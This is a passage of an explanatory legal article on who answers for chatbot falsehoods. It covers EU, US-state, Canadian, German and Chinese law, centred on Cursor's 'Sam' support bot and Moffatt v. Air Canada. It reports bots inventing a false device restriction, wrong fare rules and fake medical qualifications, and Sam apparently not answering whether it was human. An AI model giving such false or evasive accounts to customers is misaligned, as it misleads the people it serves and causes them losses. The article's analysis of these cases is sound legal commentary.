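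That date seems not to have changed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying several parts of the Act, but the proposal did not change the chatbot duty. A company that uses a bot like Sam to serve customers in the EU therefore very probably has to disclose it now, even if the company is American. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction, so an ambiguous signature would probably not qualify. The duty falls on the provider, which includes a company that has a bot built for it and runs it under its own name. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

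The Act gives a misled customer much less. In a case about Google's search summaries, a Munich regional court noted that the Act itself only lets people complain to the supervising authority, though they keep any remedies under other laws (LG München I, 2026).

The commenter could have made a better case from one of those other laws. A 2005 EU directive that applied in April 2025 bans misleading commercial practices. It doesn't require companies to label every bot, so a customer would have to argue that concealing the bot, or stating the false rule, was likely to change a consumer's decision, such as whether to keep a subscription. The directive also protects only consumers, and many programmers subscribe to Cursor for their work.

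In the United States, whether a company must disclose that a bot is a bot depends largely on state law. Since July 2019, California, where Anysphere is based, has banned using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity. The ban applies only if the aim is to deceive them about the content of a message in order to sell something or influence a vote. Sam's email answered a complaint and sold nothing. The law also defines "online" in terms of public-facing websites and applications, so it may not cover email. California's newer law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, exempts bots used only for customer service.

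Utah's law fits this case more closely. Since May 2024 it has required businesses covered by the state's consumer protection laws to tell customers who ask that they are dealing with generative AI. If the user who asked Sam whether it was human lived in Utah, Sam's failure to answer may have broken that law. A 2025 amendment narrowed the duty to clear and unambiguous requests, but a plain "are you human?" would still qualify. Utah also doesn't accept "the AI made the statement" as a defense to a violation of its consumer protection laws.

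Maine enacted its chatbot law in June 2025, two months after the Sam incident, and it took effect that September. A business that uses a chatbot in trade with consumers must give clear and conspicuous notice that the bot isn't a person if a reasonable consumer might mistake it for one. The requirement applies whether or not the consumer asks, and a violation doesn't require proof that the business intended to deceive. Of the three states' laws, Maine's would be the hardest to satisfy with an email signed "Sam".

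### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

These laws deal with a bot's identity, but a customer who knows the bot is a machine can still lose money by believing it. This happened to the customer in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. The bot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's bereavement page, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee quoted a reduced fare of about C$380 each way. There was no evidence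 that the employee mentioned applying after travel.

Moffatt paid $794.98 to fly to Toronto and $845.38 to fly back, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. After months of emails, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the bot's answer. An employee admitted that the answer contained "misleading words" but pointed out the link to the correct page. The airline also offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt said they had not accepted.

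Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". That phrase is Rivers's description of the defense, though Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) and other accounts attribute it to the airline. Rivers called the argument "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site, including both fixed pages and the bot's replies.

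Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. To succeed, a customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. The duty followed from the relationship between a business and its customer. Rivers found that Air Canada was negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline answered that the correct rule was on another page, but didn't explain why customers should trust that page more than the bot, or why they should have to check one part of a website against another. It also relied on its contract terms but didn't produce them.

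Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, or $812.02 in total. The damages should have been $670.88, but Rivers made two $10 errors. Rivers put the price of the two tickets at $1,630.36 instead of $1,640.36, and set the reduced fare for the first flight $10 too high.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, even in British Columbia, and Air Canada presented a weak case. It is also unclear whether its bot hallucinated, as Sam did. Moffatt used the bot nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the airline gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. An employee could have written the wrong rule. But the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, or on whether the customer mistakes the bot for a person, since both sides accepted that Moffatt had not been chatting with an employee.

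### What a Cursor customer could have claimed

Moffatt spent money to get a benefit that Air Canada's bot had offered, whereas Sam announced a restriction, which gave customers nothing to claim. A Cursor customer could probably have met most of the elements in *Moffatt*, because Sam's statement was false, it concerned Anysphere's own product, and support is a reasonable place to ask about the rules. Loss would be harder to prove, as shown by these examples, which are based on a price of $20 a month and a customer whose time is worth $60 an hour.

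| What the customer did after reading Sam's answer | Possible loss |
|---|---|
| Bought a second subscription and cancelled it after a month | $20 |
| Bought a second subscription, missed the correction and kept paying for a year | $240 |
| Cancelled and moved at once to a competitor with the same price | Up to $20 for the unused part of the month |
| Stopped looking for a fix and spent five minutes a day logging in again for ten days | $50 |

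A refund would cancel the first of these losses and perhaps the third. The $50 of lost time is harder to recover because the bug caused the logouts, and Sam's answer caused only the part that a true answer would have prevented. That part might have been most of the lost time if support could have told the customer to go back to version 0.48.7, or none of it if the true answer was "we don't know yet". The customer could have sought compensation for the bug itself, but that claim would not depend on Sam's reply, and software companies' terms commonly exclude or limit such claims.

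Few people would sue over $20, and nobody appears to have sued Anysphere over Sam's email. If damages were the only remedy, a company would have little legal reason to stop its bot from inventing restrictions, even if it had to pay for discounts the bot invented.

### Rulings and regulators in 2025 and 2026

In Germany, a consumer association can ask a court to prohibit a misleading commercial statement even if no customer has lost anything. On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm granted such an order over a chatbot used by Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments. The judgment, which the claimant Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published, concerns answers the bot gave on 3 April 2025, days before Cursor's users began to complain of logouts. When asked about the two doctors who manage the company, the bot replied that they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery.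 They had no such qualification, and two other specialist titles the bot gave them don't exist.

Aesthetify argued that the bot's answers weren't the company's own conduct. It said the bot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities, an outside firm had built it, and its training material contained no false information about the doctors. It also argued that the public knows AI makes mistakes. The court held that a company acts through the software it uses, even if no person decides each answer. It cited a 2021 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice about a program that generated contracts. The court also found that Aesthetify had enough control over the bot, because after the complaint the company had changed the bot's instructions and added a filter that blocked the word for "specialist".

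The court threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each further violation and ordered Aesthetify to pay the association €260 in costs. It also allowed an appeal, and the ruling was not yet final in June 2026. Eckert suggested that month that Swiss courts would probably decide similarly. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) compared Aesthetify's defense to Air Canada's.

The Hamm court's reasoning would fit Sam quite well. Commercial conduct under German law includes how a company carries out a contract after a sale, so an email to an existing subscriber could qualify. A false one-device rule could easily lead someone to cancel or buy a second subscription. Soon after the complaint, Anysphere, too, changed how its bot's replies appeared, which suggests it had the kind of control the court relied on.

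The Munich case about Google tested the effect of a label more directly. Google's AI-written summary, under the heading "Overview with AI", had linked a publishing house and its subsidiary to scams and subscription traps. The publishers said it had mixed them up with other companies. On 28 May 2026 LG München I issued a preliminary order against most of the statements, holding that the summaries were Google's own content and not just search results. Connor, reporting for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, writes that the court rejected Google's argument that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Google announced an appeal. The publishers were the subject of the false statements, not customers who had relied on them, but the ruling still gives a company little reason to expect that a label will excuse a false answer.

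A Chinese court reached a different result. In June 2025 a user named Liang asked an AI system about a university, and it described a campus that didn't exist. When Liang produced evidence of the error, the system promised compensation if it was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued the developer there for nearly 10,000 yuan, according to the Chinese news site Sixth Tone. The court dismissed the claim in January 2026, holding that an AI has no legal standing of its own and that its promise didn't count as the developer's. Neither side appealed. The law firm Gowling WLG described the court's approach as based on fault, so that an inaccurate answer alone doesn't make the provider liable.

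Rivers and the Hangzhou court agreed that a chatbot isn't a legal person. Rivers concluded that the chatbot's words must therefore be the airline's, while the Hangzhou court concluded that the promise was nobody's. The bots' different jobs may explain much of this difference. Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university unconnected to the company that ran it, while Air Canada had put its bot on its website to answer questions about its own fares. Sam's job was like the Air Canada bot's. Schneier on Security argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, and this is most persuasive for a support bot, which a company uses in place of an employee.

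PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*, a trade article from July 2026, goes further, concluding that courts, regulators and insurers "now agree" that a company is responsible for what its model said. The Hangzhou ruling is an exception, and both German rulings were still open to appeal when the article appeared. The article also calls Cursor "the next test" after Air Canada, but no court had ruled on Cursor. Its example of regulatory action is only a warning from FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA listed hallucinations as a compliance concern and told firms to develop procedures for AI agents that might act beyond what a user intended.

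In May 2025, a month after Sam's email, Lloyd's of London introduced a policy through the startup Armilla that covers businesses against court claims by customers or other people harmed when an AI product performs badly. It would have done little for Anysphere, because its customers could cancel without going to court.
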